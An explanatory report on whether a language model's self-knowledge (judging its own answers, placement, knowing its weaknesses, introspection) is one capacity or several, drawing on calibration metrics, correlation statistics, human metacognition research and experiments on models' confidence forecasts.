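# Is a language model's self-knowledge one capacity or several?

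## Four kinds of self-knowledge and how each is scored

A large language model is a computer program that has learned, from a very large body of text, to continue whatever text it receives. Self-knowledge here means accurate information that a model has, and can use or report, about its own answers, abilities, tendencies or internal states. The term does not imply consciousness. In *AI Awareness*, Li, Shi and colleagues (2025) likewise treat awareness as a function that researchers can measure, and set consciousness aside because there is no convincing test for it.

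Suppose a user gives a model a chemistry problem and, after it answers, asks it four more questions. Each question tests a different kind of self-knowledge, and each reply is scored against a different fact.

| Kind of self-knowledge | Question to the model | What makes the reply true or false |
|---|---|---|
| Judging one's own answer | Is this answer right? | The correct solution to the problem |
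| Placement | Would you beat that other model here? | Both models' results on the same problems |
| Knowing one's weaknesses | Which kinds of task are you bad at? | The model's success rates, by kind of task |
| Introspective report | What are you representing now? | The model's internal state at that moment |

Of the four kinds, judging an answer is the least obviously self-knowledge. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) point out in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* that whether an answer is correct is a fact about the world, even when the model proposed the answer. In their experiments, a model could not distinguish text it had written from text that someone else had supplied. They therefore separated two probabilities. P(True) is the probability a model gives to a particular answer being correct. P(IK), for "I know", is the probability that the model will answer a given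 question correctly, before any answer has been proposed. To find the true value of P(IK), an experimenter asks the model the question many times and calculates the share of correct answers. That share is a fact about the model, but Kadavath and colleagues concede that a model might predict it just by learning how hard the question is for anyone.

To judge its placement, a model needs information about its rival as well as itself. It could forecast its own score exactly and still get its rank wrong by misjudging the rival, or overrate both by the same amount and get the rank right. A weakness can only be established statistically, over many answers, and the result depends on how the examiner divides tasks into kinds. Introspective reports have no answer key, so researchers have to read the model's state from its activations, the arrays of numbers it computes on the way to an output, or put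 a state there themselves, as in concept injection.

Other authors divide the field differently. *Metacognition in LLMs* (Liu, Gani and colleagues, 2026) surveys work on metacognition, which means monitoring and regulating one's own thinking. It has separate headings for confidence, prediction of task performance, awareness of knowledge limits and introspection, but none for placement. Li and colleagues count confidence as metacognition but put the limits of a system's knowledge under self-awareness, with identity and memory. The four-way division is therefore provisional, and worth keeping only if the four kinds behave differently when tested.

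### Stated confidence and answer probability

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given some text, it computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. A program picks a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again, building the answer one token at a time. Training sets the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it turns text into probabilities. Fine-tuning adjusts the weights of an already trained model through further training, usually on a smaller and more selective set of examples. Companies use it to turn a model that continues text into an assistant, often using people's ratings of its replies to guide the training.

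Two different numbers can be called a model's confidence. Suppose a multiple-choice question has options A to D, and the model gives the token "B" a probability of 0.62. An experimenter with access to the output probabilities can read that number directly. The experimenter can also ask the model how sure it is, and the model may write "90%". This second number is the model's stated confidence. The model generates it from token probabilities, like any other text, and nothing in the mechanism forces it to match the 0.62. In this report, "confidence" without a further label means stated confidence.

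Answers in free text are harder to read. A long answer has a low total probability simply because it has many tokens. Cacioli (2026), in *Do LLMs Know What They Know?*, corrects for length by averaging. For an answer of L tokens, the measure is

(1/L) × Σ log p(tᵢ | t₁ … tᵢ₋₁),

the mean logarithm of each token's probability given the tokens before it. Cacioli is frank that this is a measure of fluency and reflects a model's habits of phrasing as well as the quality of its answer. Even so, Steyvers and Peters (2025), in *Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Humans and Large Language Models*, report that confidence from token probabilities tends to separate right answers from wrong ones better than the number a model states. Part of the trouble may be plain coarseness. In one experiment that Cacioli cites, more than 78% of the confidences that models stated on a scale of 0 to 100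 fell on just three round values.

### Calibration and discrimination

Confidence is well calibrated if it matches the share of answers that are right. For example, if a model makes 100 predictions with a confidence of 0.8, 80 should be correct (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017, *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*). Confidence discriminates well if it is higher on right answers than on wrong ones. A quiz of ten questions is enough to show that confidence can have one of these properties without the other.

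A constant model that gets 7 of the 10 answers right and states 70% confidence every time is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence can't help a user identify the three wrong answers. An overconfident model also gets 7 right, but it states 95% confidence in each right answer and 90% in each wrong one. Its average confidence is 93.5%, far above its 70% accuracy, yet a user who discards every answer below 95% keeps all the right answers and none of the wrong ones.

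The usual score for discrimination is the AUC, or area under the curve. It is the chance that a randomly picked right answer got higher confidence than a randomly picked wrong one, with ties counting as half. Seven right and three wrong answers make 21 pairs. The constant model ties on all of them, for an AUC of 0.5, which is the level of guessing; the overconfident model has the higher number on the right answer in all 21, for an AUC of 1. (The curve in the name plots the share of right answers above a confidence threshold against the share of wrong answers above it, as the threshold moves.)

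For calibration the common score is the expected calibration error, or ECE. Guo and colleagues sort answers into groups of similar confidence, take the gap between accuracy and mean confidence in each group, and average the gaps, weighting each by the number of answers in the group:

ECE = Σₘ (nₘ / n) × |accuracyₘ − confidenceₘ|

With ten groups of equal width, all the constant model's answers fall in one group with a gap of zero, so its ECE is zero. The overconfident model has 7 answers in a group with a gap of 0.05 and 3 in a group with a gap of 0.90, so its ECE is 0.7 × 0.05 + 0.3 × 0.90 = 0.305. These results depend heavily on the grouping. With five groups, the 90% and 95% answers fall in the same group, and the ECE drops to 0.235, the difference between the model's average confidence of 93.5% and its accuracy of 70%. Kadavath and colleagues instead put equal numbers of predictions into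 ten groups. On a quiz this short, that method would put one answer in each group and give the constant model an ECE of 0.42, so the measure needs many answers to be informative.

Someone outside the model can often repair bad calibration. If a user reads the overconfident model's 95% as 100% and its 90% as 0%, its confidence becomes perfect on both scores. Relabelling can't help the constant model, because it gives every answer the same confidence. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the answer probabilities of OpenAI's GPT-4 became less calibrated after fine-tuning on human feedback. Kadavath and colleagues saw apparent miscalibration in their own models fine-tuned this way, but a single adjustment to the spread of the output probabilities brought them fairly close to calibration on several tests.

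Cacioli concludes that ranking models by ECE can favour the less useful one. A model that states 90% confidence in every answer and is right 90% of the time has an ECE near zero. A model that states 95% when right and 60% when wrong has a worse ECE, even though a user can tell from its confidence which answers to trust. Calibration still matters to a user who takes the number at face value. *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI*, a 2026 paper, describes a judge who gives 99% to every wrong answer but can still discriminate perfectly if every right answer gets more. Anyone who acts on the 99% will be wrong every time. Real models tend to fall between these extremes. Steyvers and Peters show that on multiple-choice questions, GPT-3.5 has an AUC of 0.778 but is generally overconfident.

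An AUC also depends on the test. Fleming and Lau (2014), in *How to measure metacognition*, describe the extreme case of a person who guesses at random between two options and so cannot tell lucky hits from misses. A quiz that mixes trivial and nearly impossible items can instead raise a model's AUC, because the model can score well by noticing which questions are hard for everybody. Psychologists have a correction, the ratio meta-d'/d', which compares how well a person tells right answers from wrong ones with how well an ideal judge would do so at the same level of performance. The ratio requires a task with two alternatives. Cacioli applied it to open questions but withdrew those results after finding that the ratio is close to 1 by construction on such questions.

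Both ideas also apply to the other kinds of self-knowledge. An experimenter can ask a model for the probability that it beats each of many rivals, or for its expected accuracy on each of many kinds of task, and compare the answers with the results. For introspective reports, the experimenter can create a state on some trials and not on others; a model that always reports the state then has an AUC of 0.5. A single global self-rating does not work. Fleming and Lau give the example of a person who rates their own memory from 1 to 10. If the rating is too high, the person may be reluctant to give low marks or may be unable to judge how well their memory performs, and the experimenter cannot tell which from one number.

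### Before the attempt and after it

Fleming, Massoni and colleagues (2016), in *Metacognition about the past and future*, describe a student who makes a prospective judgement by predicting success in an exam and a retrospective one by estimating the grade afterwards. Likewise, P(IK) is prospective and P(True) is retrospective. For a language model, the boundary depends on the set-up, because a model that writes out its reasoning before stating its confidence has already completed much of its attempt at the question.

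People draw on different information when they judge their performance before a trial than when they judge it afterwards. Fleming and colleagues had 39 people decide which of two circles held more dots, at a constant level of difficulty, and rate their chance of success before some trials and after all of them. Ratings after a trial followed the speed and accuracy of the decision just made, while ratings before a trial followed the person's confidence over a longer stretch of earlier trials. Fleming and colleagues note that when difficulty is constant, a sensible way to predict success is to work out one's average success rate and state it every time. The constant model does the same, so it is well calibrated but has no discrimination.

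Evidence from direct comparisons in language models is still limited. Cacioli (2026), in *The Metacognitive Monitoring Battery*, let 20 models withdraw their answers on one task and, on another, ask for a hint or decline before answering. The tendency to withdraw wrong answers more than right ones correlated only weakly with the rate of answering directly (r = 0.17, 95% interval from −0.29 to 0.57). Twenty models are too few to establish independence, as Cacioli acknowledges. The two measures are also unlike each other. A hint halved the available credit, so answering directly was the better choice whenever a model's chance of success was above one half. A strong model that almost never asked for help may therefore have judged its chances accurately.

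### A single performance and a standing record

The psychologist John Flavell made a different distinction in 1979, in the article that gave research on metacognition much of its vocabulary. He separated the experiences that accompany a particular piece of thinking from stored knowledge about oneself and others as thinkers. The experiences, such as suddenly feeling that one has not understood what somebody just said, are part of monitoring a single performance. The stored knowledge includes one's lasting strengths and weaknesses. His example of such knowledge was a child who believes that, unlike many of her friends, she is better at arithmetic than at spelling. She could be right about her own abilities but wrong about how she compares with her friends.

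In Flavell's distinction between monitoring and stored knowledge, judging an answer counts as monitoring, while placement and knowing one's weaknesses count mostly as stored knowledge. Introspective reports can be either, since a model can report what it is representing now or what it generally tends to do.

An experiment on people shows why this distinction matters for scoring. In *Confidence–performance relationships in prospective and retrospective metacognition across local and global judgments*, Otomo and Kawachi (2026) had 26 participants rate their confidence before or after a visual task, for single trials or for runs of five. Participants with higher average confidence performed better on average in all four conditions. But a participant's confidence rose and fell with their performance only when they gave the rating afterwards. Participants therefore had some sense of their general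 level but little ability to predict when they would fall short of it.

Stored knowledge poses a further difficulty for a language model, which ordinarily carries no record of its marks from one conversation to the next. A child can learn from years of marked work that she is bad at spelling, but a model's reports about its lasting abilities have to come from its training, the text in front of it, or an estimate it makes on the spot. In principle, it could build one kind of self-knowledge from another. Its average confidence over many algebra problems is an estimate of its skill at algebra, and it could compare that estimate with a rival's results to judge its placement.

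Experiments are needed to show whether a model that does well on one of the four questions also tends to do well on the other three. The evidence from humans is mixed. Steyvers and Peters describe some processes that people seem to share across perception, memory and reasoning, and others specific to one of these domains. In the dots experiment, people who were overconfident before a trial also tended to be overconfident after it, although the two judgements drew on different cues. As of mid-2026, Liu and colleagues knew of no work on whether a single global mechanism or several specific ones produce language models' metacognitive behaviour.

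## What would show that they are one capacity

If the four kinds of self-knowledge are one capacity, models that judge their own answers well should also do well at placement, at knowing their weaknesses and at introspective reports. Training a model on one kind should improve the others, and the same internal mechanism should be at work in all four. Researchers can test these three predictions separately, by correlating scores, by training models or by intervening inside them. The results may conflict, and any of the tests can come out positive or negative for reasons unrelated to whether self-knowledge is one capacity.

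### Correlation, transfer and mechanism

A correlation test compares scores for two kinds of self-knowledge across a set of models. The correlation coefficient, r, runs from −1 to 1, where 0 means the scores have no linear relation and 1 means they rise and fall together exactly. Its square is the share of the variation in one score that the other accounts for, so a correlation of 0.5 means 25% shared variation. If the correlation is high, a company that has measured how well a model judges its own answers could guess how well the model knows its weaknesses, but it couldn't tell from the correlation why the two go together.

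Transfer experiments come closer to identifying a cause. *Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models* (Steyvers, Belem and Smyth, 2025) explains why training might transfer between two closely related tasks. In one, a model states its confidence in a single answer, and in the other, it picks which of two questions it is more likely to answer correctly. A model could make that choice by computing a hidden confidence value for each question and comparing the two. If it uses the same hidden values to state its confidence, training on either task should improve the other. In the paper's experiments, this transfer was unreliable.

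A failure to transfer is only moderate evidence for separate capacities, because training may change only the last step, in which the model turns a hidden value into words. A model that has only learned to write "60%" where it used to write "95%" has learned nothing that helps it compare two questions. Successful transfer can also mislead, because any training that makes an overconfident model more cautious will improve its calibration on many tasks. A good control is a second model trained on the same questions and confidence values, but with the values shuffled among the questions. It learns the format and the general level of caution without learning which answers deserve confidence.

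To test for a shared mechanism, researchers look for a pattern in a model's activations that tracks success on one task, then check whether it also tracks success on another. A match shows that the information is present in both cases. To show that the model uses it, they have to alter or remove the pattern and see whether the model's reports change on both tasks. If they change on only one, the result is a dissociation, but this may just mean that one task is easier to disrupt. The case for separate mechanisms is much stronger if one intervention impairs only the first task and a different intervention impairs only the second.

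### How the tests can disagree

If language models judged their answers with one mechanism and reported their internal states with another, and both mechanisms improved as models got larger, scores on the two tasks would correlate strongly across a range of small and large models. But training or removing either mechanism would not change the other.

A single internal confidence signal might feed two kinds of report, while models differ in how well they turn the signal into each. The mechanism test would then be positive, but the correlation across models would be close to zero. The correlation would also be close to zero if every model were equally good at both kinds of report, because there would be no differences to correlate.

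*Domain-General and Domain-Specific Patterns of Activity Supporting Metacognition in Human Prefrontal Cortex* (Morales, Lau and Fleming, 2018) reports a result of this kind in people. Participants in a brain scanner did a perception task, choosing the brighter of two images, and a memory task, choosing which of two images they had just studied. On half the trials, they rated their confidence from 1 to 4. Average accuracy was almost the same for perception (77%) and memory (78%). The researchers computed metacognitive efficiency (meta-d'/d') for the 24 people in the final analysis. Efficiency in perception did not correlate with efficiency in memory (r = −0.08).

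The brain scans gave a different result from the correlation. Morales and colleagues trained a classifier to tell high from low confidence using brain activity in one task, and tested it on the other. It did better than chance in a region on the inner surface of the frontal lobe and in the precuneus, further back. In the right rostrolateral prefrontal cortex, near the front of the brain, a classifier reached 62% accuracy within a task, where guessing gives 50%, but did not carry over between tasks. So the brain appears to have a generic confidence signal alongside task-specific ones. With 24 people, though, the correlation has a 95% interval of roughly −0.47 to 0.34, so the two results may disagree less than they seem to.

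The opposite conflict also occurs. *Thinking about thinking*, a meta-analysis of brain imaging studies, notes that even correlated metacognitive abilities can be associated with different patterns of brain structure.

Mazancieux, Pereira and colleagues (2023), in *Towards a common conceptual space for metacognition in perception and memory*, describe four arrangements that could explain such results. Under strong generality, one module monitors every domain. Under weak generality, each domain has its own module, but the modules share some processes in some circumstances. Under full specificity, the modules share no processes. Under spurious generality, something like attention or mood affects both the performance and the judgement of it in every domain, so the judgements correlate without sharing any machinery.

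### General ability

General ability is the most likely reason that separate self-knowledge capacities would look like one, because larger and better-trained models score higher on almost everything. If two self-knowledge scores each correlate at 0.7 with accuracy on standard benchmarks across models, and nothing else connects them, they will correlate with each other at 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49.

The remedy is the partial correlation, the correlation that remains between two measures once a third has been accounted for. For scores x and y and general ability z, it is

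r(xy·z) = (r(xy) − r(xz) × r(yz)) / √((1 − r(xz)²) × (1 − r(yz)²)).

In the example, the partial correlation is zero. If the two scores had correlated at 0.6, the partial correlation would have been 0.22, so ability would have accounted for most of an apparently strong relation.

Holding ability constant works only as well as ability is measured. If random error in the benchmarks lowers both scores' correlations with ability from 0.7 to 0.56, the partial correlation between two scores that only ability connects is 0.26 instead of zero. Holding ability constant can also remove some of the self-knowledge under study, because a model that notices its own mistakes can correct them before it answers, which raises its accuracy. Both raw and partial correlations are therefore worth reporting. The choice of score also matters. Rahnev (2025) tested 17 measures of metacognition used in research on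 people and found that many depend strongly on task performance.

A fixed habit of speech can make a model's calibration errors correlate across tests even without a shared capacity. A model that always states 90% confidence, for example, will look overconfident on every hard test. People have such habits too. *Psychiatrically relevant signatures of domain-general decision-making and metacognition in the general population* compared 473 people's judgements on a perception task and a knowledge task. Their average confidence correlated at 0.52 between the tasks, but their metacognitive efficiency at only 0.09. Correlations in discrimination are therefore better evidence for a shared capacity than correlations in average confidence. Part of the gap between 0.52 and 0.09 may be due to measurement, however, since average confidence is probably easier to measure precisely than efficiency.

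### Noisy scores and few models

Random error in a test hides correlations. A test's reliability is the share of the variation in its scores that reflects real differences, and researchers estimate it by correlating two halves of the test or two separate sittings. The correlation they observe between two tests is

r(observed) = r(true) × √(reliability of x × reliability of y).

If two kinds of self-knowledge truly correlate at 0.8 and each test has a reliability of 0.5, the observed correlation will be 0.8 × √(0.5 × 0.5) = 0.4, so the two capacities will seem to share 16% of their variation when they actually share 64%.

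Reliability could realistically be that low. Rahnev found that the 17 measures were very reliable between halves of a test, but that most had poor reliability between sittings. In a 2023 review, Mazancieux and colleagues describe even the reliability between halves as low for metacognitive efficiency. Longer tests are more reliable, which may explain part of the difference between these findings. For a language model, a second sitting could mean the same questions in different words. If the model's score changes a lot with the wording, it is a poor measure of a lasting ability, however many questions the test contains.

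Anyone who knows the reliabilities can reverse the formula and divide 0.4 by 0.5 to recover 0.8. This correction doesn't make up for having too few models. To find the range of true values that fits an observed correlation, statisticians convert r to z = ½ ln((1 + r) / (1 − r)), add and subtract 1.96 / √(n − 3), where n is the number of models, and convert back. With 18 models and an observed correlation of 0.4, the 95% interval runs from about −0.08 to 0.73, so the two kinds of self-knowledge could be unrelated or strongly correlated. Correcting for reliability widens the interval, which then runs from about −0.16 to above 1, the largest possible correlation.

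If the measured correlation is 0.4, a study needs 25 models for the confidence interval to exclude zero, and about 275 to narrow the interval to 0.1 on either side. A finding of "no significant correlation" across 18 models is therefore very weak evidence that no correlation exists.

Even these figures assume that each model is an independent case, but companies often release several sizes and versions of one model, built with similar data and methods. If the 18 models came from six families and the models in each family were near copies, the study would have about six independent cases, and the interval around 0.4 would run from −0.61 to 0.91. Families can also create a correlation between abilities that depend on different mechanisms, because a company that trains carefully for both calibration and candour about weaknesses will produce several models that are good at both. One safeguard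 is to check whether the correlation also appears within each family.

### People judging their memory and their perception

Psychologists have faced the same problems, and used the same methods, with human subjects, who are easier to find in large numbers. In most studies, they ask people the same question ("how sure are you?") in different domains, which shows whether one kind of self-knowledge is general across them. That is a narrower question than whether four kinds of self-knowledge are one capacity.

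Small studies often found no link between people's metacognition for memory and for perception. Morales and colleagues' study is one example. Another, *Metacognitive Domains Are Not Aligned along a Dimension of Internal-External Information Source*, reported a correlation of −0.17 for 24 people, with an interval from −0.53 to 0.17. Results were clearer within perception. In their 2023 review, Mazancieux and colleagues cite earlier work that found a general ability to tell one's right answers from wrong ones across vision, hearing and touch. They add that inconsistent measures and small samples may explain the low correlations between memory and perception.

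Mazancieux, Fleming and colleagues (2020), in *Is There a G Factor for Metacognition?*, aimed to test enough people to settle the question. They gave 181 young adults four tasks of 40 trials each: remembering word pairs, answering general knowledge questions, judging which circle held more dots, and manipulating strings of letters and numbers. On each trial, participants chose between two options and then rated their confidence from 0 to 100%. The correlations in metacognitive efficiency between pairs of tasks ranged from 0.28 to 0.69. Five of the six were clearly above zero, including some between tasks in which performance itself was unrelated. The interval for the sixth, between word memory and dot perception, included zero.

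These numbers depend heavily on the analysis, so we can be more confident that some link exists than of how large it is. Mazancieux and colleagues used a hierarchical model, which estimates all the participants together and allows for the noise in each person's score. When they scored each person separately, the correlations fell to between 0.05 and 0.25. In their simulations, the hierarchical method did better when each person had only 40 trials, as expected from the attenuation formula. But the 2023 review warns that hierarchical estimates can also inflate correlations, and the team's preregistered plan did not include this analysis. *Multidomain Metacognitive Task Assessment*, a later pilot study, reports that a reanalysis of the team's data found substantial ceiling effects and missing confidence ratings.

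Mazancieux and colleagues also suggest that the general component behind the link may be an ability to judge how difficult an item is. The strongest correlation was between general knowledge and dot perception, two tasks in which people can easily see which items are hard. Everyone can see that comparing 50 dots with 49 is hard, and most people can tell that a question about an obscure actor is harder than one about a famous actor. A language model with this ability could do well on several tests of self-knowledge while using only shared difficulty, the part that is the same for all models.

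Later work supports a modest general component. *Domain generality in metacognitive ability* (Lund, Correa and colleagues, 2025), a preregistered study, tested perception, memory for recent events, and general knowledge of nutrition and economics. After controlling for cognitive ability, it estimated that metacognition in different domains shares up to 15–20% of its variation, equivalent to correlations of about 0.39 to 0.45. The weakest correlation was between nutrition and economics, even though those two tests used the same format and were matched for difficulty. If the general component simply followed the similarity of tasks, that correlation should have been the strongest.

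Factor analysis is a way to find a small number of underlying variables that could produce a table of correlations. *Metacognition in Decision-Making Across Domains and Modalities* applied it to ten tasks from three studies of people, with between 253 and 547 participants. The results favoured weak generality, with one module for perceptual tasks and another for cognitive ones. *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition* (2026) applies the same method to the confidence judgements of 20 language models.

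Evidence on mechanisms also supports an intermediate view, in which a general component works alongside specialised ones. Rouault, Lebreton and Pessiglione (2023), in *A shared brain system forming confidence judgment across cognitive domains*, found that confidence in two different tasks was associated with activity in the same brain regions. But Fleming, Ryu and colleagues (2014), in *Domain-specific impairment in metacognitive accuracy following anterior prefrontal lesions*, found that patients with damage at the front of the brain were poor at judging their own perception but normal at judging their own memory. The 2023 review describes the reverse pattern in healthy people: magnetic stimulation that disrupted the precuneus changed metacognition for memory but not for vision. These opposite patterns are hard to explain by one task being easier to disrupt than the other. The reviewers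 found no evidence for strong generality.

Fewer studies compare different kinds of self-knowledge in the same people, and their results tend to suggest that the kinds are separate. *The many facets of metacognition* gave 128 people a memory task, asking them to rate their confidence on each trial and judge their overall performance before and after the task. It also measured their general knowledge of their own thinking. The confidence ratings and overall judgements were related to one another, but this general knowledge did not predict how well a person's confidence separated right answers from wrong ones. *Age-related decreases in global metacognition are independent of local metacognition* found that, among 304 adults, people's overall evaluation of their abilities declined with age, independently of how well they judged single answers. By analogy, a language model could have poor knowledge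 of its weaknesses even if its confidence in individual answers is informative. The analogy is loose, since people, unlike models, can draw on a record of their past results.

### Introspection as one process or many

Philosophers have a parallel dispute about introspection, the way people learn about their own current mental states. Eric Schwitzgebel defends pluralism in his 2012 essay *Introspection, What?*, arguing that introspective judgements come from a shifting mixture of processes rather than from one mechanism or a small set of them. On his view, a single judgement can draw on several processes, and different judgements can draw on different ones. For instance, someone wondering whether they are angry may notice a tight jaw, hear the edge in their voice and recall a recent insult, but may use none of these cues to tell whether they are picturing a house.

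Other philosophers describe self-knowledge as more unified. In *Mindreading* (2003), Shaun Nichols and Stephen Stich propose a few dedicated monitoring mechanisms, with one for states such as beliefs and desires and at least one more for perceptual experiences. They also separate detecting a mental state from reasoning about it, so a person could know what they believe while being wrong about why they believe it. Alex Byrne proposes a still more unified account in *Transparency and Self-Knowledge* (2018). He argues that you find out whether you believe it will rain by considering the weather, not your own mind. If you conclude that it will rain, you may infer that you believe it. Byrne argues that we can know our perceptions, desires and other mental states through the same kind of inference from the world to the mind.

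The disagreement is partly about what counts as one process. Byrne's account uses the same pattern of inference throughout, but inferences about the weather and about what is worth wanting draw on different information and can fail independently. Schwitzgebel could count those as two processes, and Byrne as one method with two inputs. Mazancieux and colleagues make a similar point about the brain, where several regions, each specific to a task, might carry out the same computation. A language model might apply one procedure to every question about itself but have good information for only some of them. Its scores would then look like those of a model with several capacities. Training on one kind of question would help with the others only where the problem was the procedure rather than the information.

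## Predicting whether one's own answer is correct

Researchers have studied a model's ability to predict whether its own answer is correct more than any other kind of self-knowledge, and even this ability may involve several capacities. A model that forecasts its success well may simply recognise which questions are hard for everyone. It may also detect how strongly it favours one answer, or have learned in training how well it does on similar questions. These sources of information may all lead to the same forecast on an easy quiz but can lead to different forecasts on a hard one.

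### The findings of 2022 and their limits

Much of the later research builds on experiments by Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic, who tested models with between 800 million and 52 billion weights. They had a model answer a question, then showed it the question and its answer and measured P(True), the probability it gave to the answer being true. The largest model's answers were correct far more often when P(True) was above 0.5 than they were overall. Without worked examples in the prompt, however, P(True) was poorly calibrated and mostly near 0.5. On short questions, a model also judged an answer more accurately if it first saw five of its own attempts at the question. One likely reason is that the attempts show how consistent the model's answers are.

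To train P(IK), the researchers sampled 30 answers to each question in a large trivia set. They gave the model an extra output and fine-tuned it to predict the share of those answers that were right. One version trained only on trivia, and another on trivia, arithmetic, missing words and programming. Neither trained on mathematical word problems. The table gives the AUC of the largest model's P(IK) on new questions.

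| Test | Trained on trivia only | Trained on four tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.864 | 0.873 |
| Arithmetic | 0.928 | 0.987 |
| Missing word in a story | 0.606 | 0.853 |
| Programming in Python | 0.687 | 0.881 |
| Mathematical word problems | 0.624 | 0.752 |

The version trained only on trivia did better than chance on every test, but much worse on most of them than on trivia. It predicted a low probability of answering correctly for almost all the missing-word questions, so it was very poorly calibrated on them. Arithmetic was the exception, perhaps because the length of the numbers indicates how hard a calculation is for anyone.

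P(IK) also depended on information in the prompt, although nobody had trained the model for this. The largest model gave itself an 18% chance of knowing which state's rodeo hall of fame was established in 2013. The figure rose to 78% when a Wikipedia article about the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame preceded the question.

Kadavath and colleagues tested whether P(IK) reflected the model or only the question by comparing two models of the same design trained on different text. On the trivia test, only model A was right on 650 questions, and only model B was right on 826. A's average P(IK) was 0.463 on the questions that only A got right and 0.408 on those that only B got right. B's averages were 0.477 on its own questions and 0.409 on A's. Model-specific knowledge should have mattered most on these questions, but the differences were only 5.5 percentage points for A and 6.8 for B.

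They also trained each model to predict the other's results. Model B was better than model A at predicting B's results (an AUC of 0.872 against 0.846), but the two were equally good at predicting A's. The researchers called this mixed but encouraging.

Later studies have been less favourable, partly because they measure something different. Kadavath and colleagues measured confidence from output probabilities and a specially trained output, but most users see only what a model states. According to *Agentic Large Language Models*, models are mostly overconfident when they state their confidence in words. Kim and Moon (2026), in *Do Vision-Language Models Know Their Own Visual Weaknesses?*, found that the probabilities of a model's answers contained information about its performance that its stated confidence lacked. *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition* adds to the doubt about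 question difficulty, reporting that a model's estimate of difficulty is about as informative about another model's performance as about its own.

### Forecasts on programming work

A wrong forecast matters little in a quiz but can have serious consequences when a model works as an agent, carrying out a long task with software tools. Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) therefore tested forecasts on programming in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* In their first experiment, models from the Llama, GPT and Claude families estimated their chance of solving each of 1,140 short Python tasks, which they attempted separately. The researchers switched off hidden reasoning so that no model could solve a task before making its forecast.

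Every model overestimated its success rate on the programming tasks, even though the prompt warned that failing after a confident forecast would be a very serious mistake. Most still predicted better than chance which tasks they would solve (AUC above 0.5). Newer and larger models were not generally better at this. Among the Claude models, overconfidence fell and discrimination appeared to rise with general capability, but the Llama and GPT models showed no such trend, and several of them discriminated better than most Claude models. A model that is better at programming is therefore not always better at predicting its own success.

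In the second experiment, a model received nine offers of work in a row, each for one Python task, and could accept or decline. It earned a dollar for a correct solution and lost a dollar for an incorrect one, and it could see all its earlier decisions and results. The researchers ran 512 such sequences. They drew the tasks from 271 that every model in the original group could solve and 193 that none of them could, so that each model had an even chance of being able to do the next task. This limits what the experiment can show about self-knowledge, because a model could have made every decision correctly by judging which tasks were hard for all the models, without knowing anything specific to itself.

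Some models learned from their failures. By the fifth offer, Claude Sonnet 3.5 was accepting about half of the contracts, which is the ideal rate, and its profits rose. GPT-4.1 hardly changed its behaviour and made almost no profit. Sonnet's AUC did not improve, so it had not become better at telling which contracts were risky. It earned more because it became more cautious and used the discrimination it already had to refuse the contracts it rated least likely to succeed. Every model was still overconfident after eight contracts, with an average forecast above 50%.

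In the third experiment, ten OpenAI and Anthropic models attempted 499 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark in which a model repairs a fault in an existing software project. After each step, such as running a command, the model stated its chance of eventual success. Most of the models did not forecast better as they learned more about the task, although Barkan and colleagues had expected them to. All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked, and only GPT-4o became much less so. Four of the ten models were significantly better at distinguishing their successes from their failures after submitting their work than after the first step.

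The Sonnet models' confidence rose quickly on the tasks they would go on to solve, so their AUC improved at first. On the tasks they would fail, their confidence rose more slowly but kept rising, and by the late steps their AUC was lower than at the start. Most of the OpenAI models instead improved step by step. Models that wrote out long reasoning did no better than the others, which surprised the researchers.

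The most recent models in these experiments, GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, date from late 2025, so the finding that all models are overconfident may already be out of date. Kim and Moon found in November 2026 that some of the strongest commercial models underestimated their accuracy on visual tasks. The finding about discrimination matters more here, because a model can become more cautious without getting better at identifying which of its answers are wrong.

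### Ten models trained to predict their own accuracy

*LLMs learn different forms of metacognition* (Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer, 2026) examines what a model learns when it is trained to predict whether its own answers are correct. The study used ten open-weight models and three sets of multiple-choice questions, covering academic subjects, medicine and arithmetic. Two of the sets came in both 4-option and 10-option versions, making five datasets. The models answered without writing out any reasoning, and a model's accuracy on a question was defined as the probability it gave to the correct option.

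The researchers then gave each model a probe, a simple formula that turns the model's final activations into a number between 0 and 1. They trained the probe, together with a small set of extra weights inside the model, to predict the original model's accuracy from the question and its options alone. They tested each model on whole topics left out of the training data, such as ophthalmology for a model trained on surgery and pharmacology.

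Before training, the percentages that the models stated had almost no relation to their accuracy on the held-out topics (r = 0.04). After training, the correlation was 0.73, and it rose for every model and every dataset. Training may not explain the whole improvement, because the first correlation uses percentages the models wrote as text and the second uses the output of a probe. The untrained models were also handicapped by receiving the question as raw text, without the chat format that assistants are trained on, and by having only five tokens for a reply. Yax and colleagues mainly wanted to find out what the trained estimates were tracking.

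They considered two candidates, accuracy itself and output consistency, which is how concentrated the model's answers are on one option. For M options with probabilities p₁ to p_M,

consistency = 1 − H / log M, where H = −Σ pⱼ log pⱼ.

H is the entropy, a measure of how widely the probability is spread. Consistency ranges from 0, when all the options are equally likely, to 1, when one option has all the probability. Suppose a model gives four options the probabilities 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01. Its entropy is 0.168, the logarithm of 4 is 1.386, and its consistency is 1 − 0.168/1.386, or about 0.88. Its consistency is the same whichever option is correct, but its accuracy is 0.97 if the favoured option is correct and 0.01 if another one is.

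On the medical questions, Qwen3.5-9B's trained confidence correlated at 0.94 with its consistency and at 0.81 with its accuracy. Confidence was high on questions that the model reliably got right, lower where its answers varied, and high again on many questions where it reliably chose the same wrong option. On arithmetic, the same model's confidence correlated at 0.99 with accuracy and at 0.84 with consistency. The other models mostly showed the same contrast. On average, confidence correlated more strongly with consistency on the academic and medical questions, by 0.12, and more strongly with accuracy on arithmetic, by 0.27.

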